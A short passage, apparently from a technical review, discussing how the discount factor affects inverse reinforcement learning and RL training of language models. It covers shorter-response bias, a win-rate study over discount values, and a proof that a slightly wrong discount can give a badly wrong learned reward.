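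A shorter horizon can hurt language models, though. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a discount factor below 1 favors shorter responses. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the 300th token is worth about 5% of one at the start. When Li and colleagues varied γ from 0.93 to 1 in their reinforcement learning stage, the win rate was highest at 1. They had 100,000 demonstrations, so overfitting may have been less of a problem than in the small grids.

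These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward. The proof concerns the reward itself, with unlimited data, while Xu and colleagues used little data and counted the states where the policy's action differed from the expert's. A deliberately short horizon can therefore produce a better imitator, but the reward learned with it may be a poor guide to what the expert wants.
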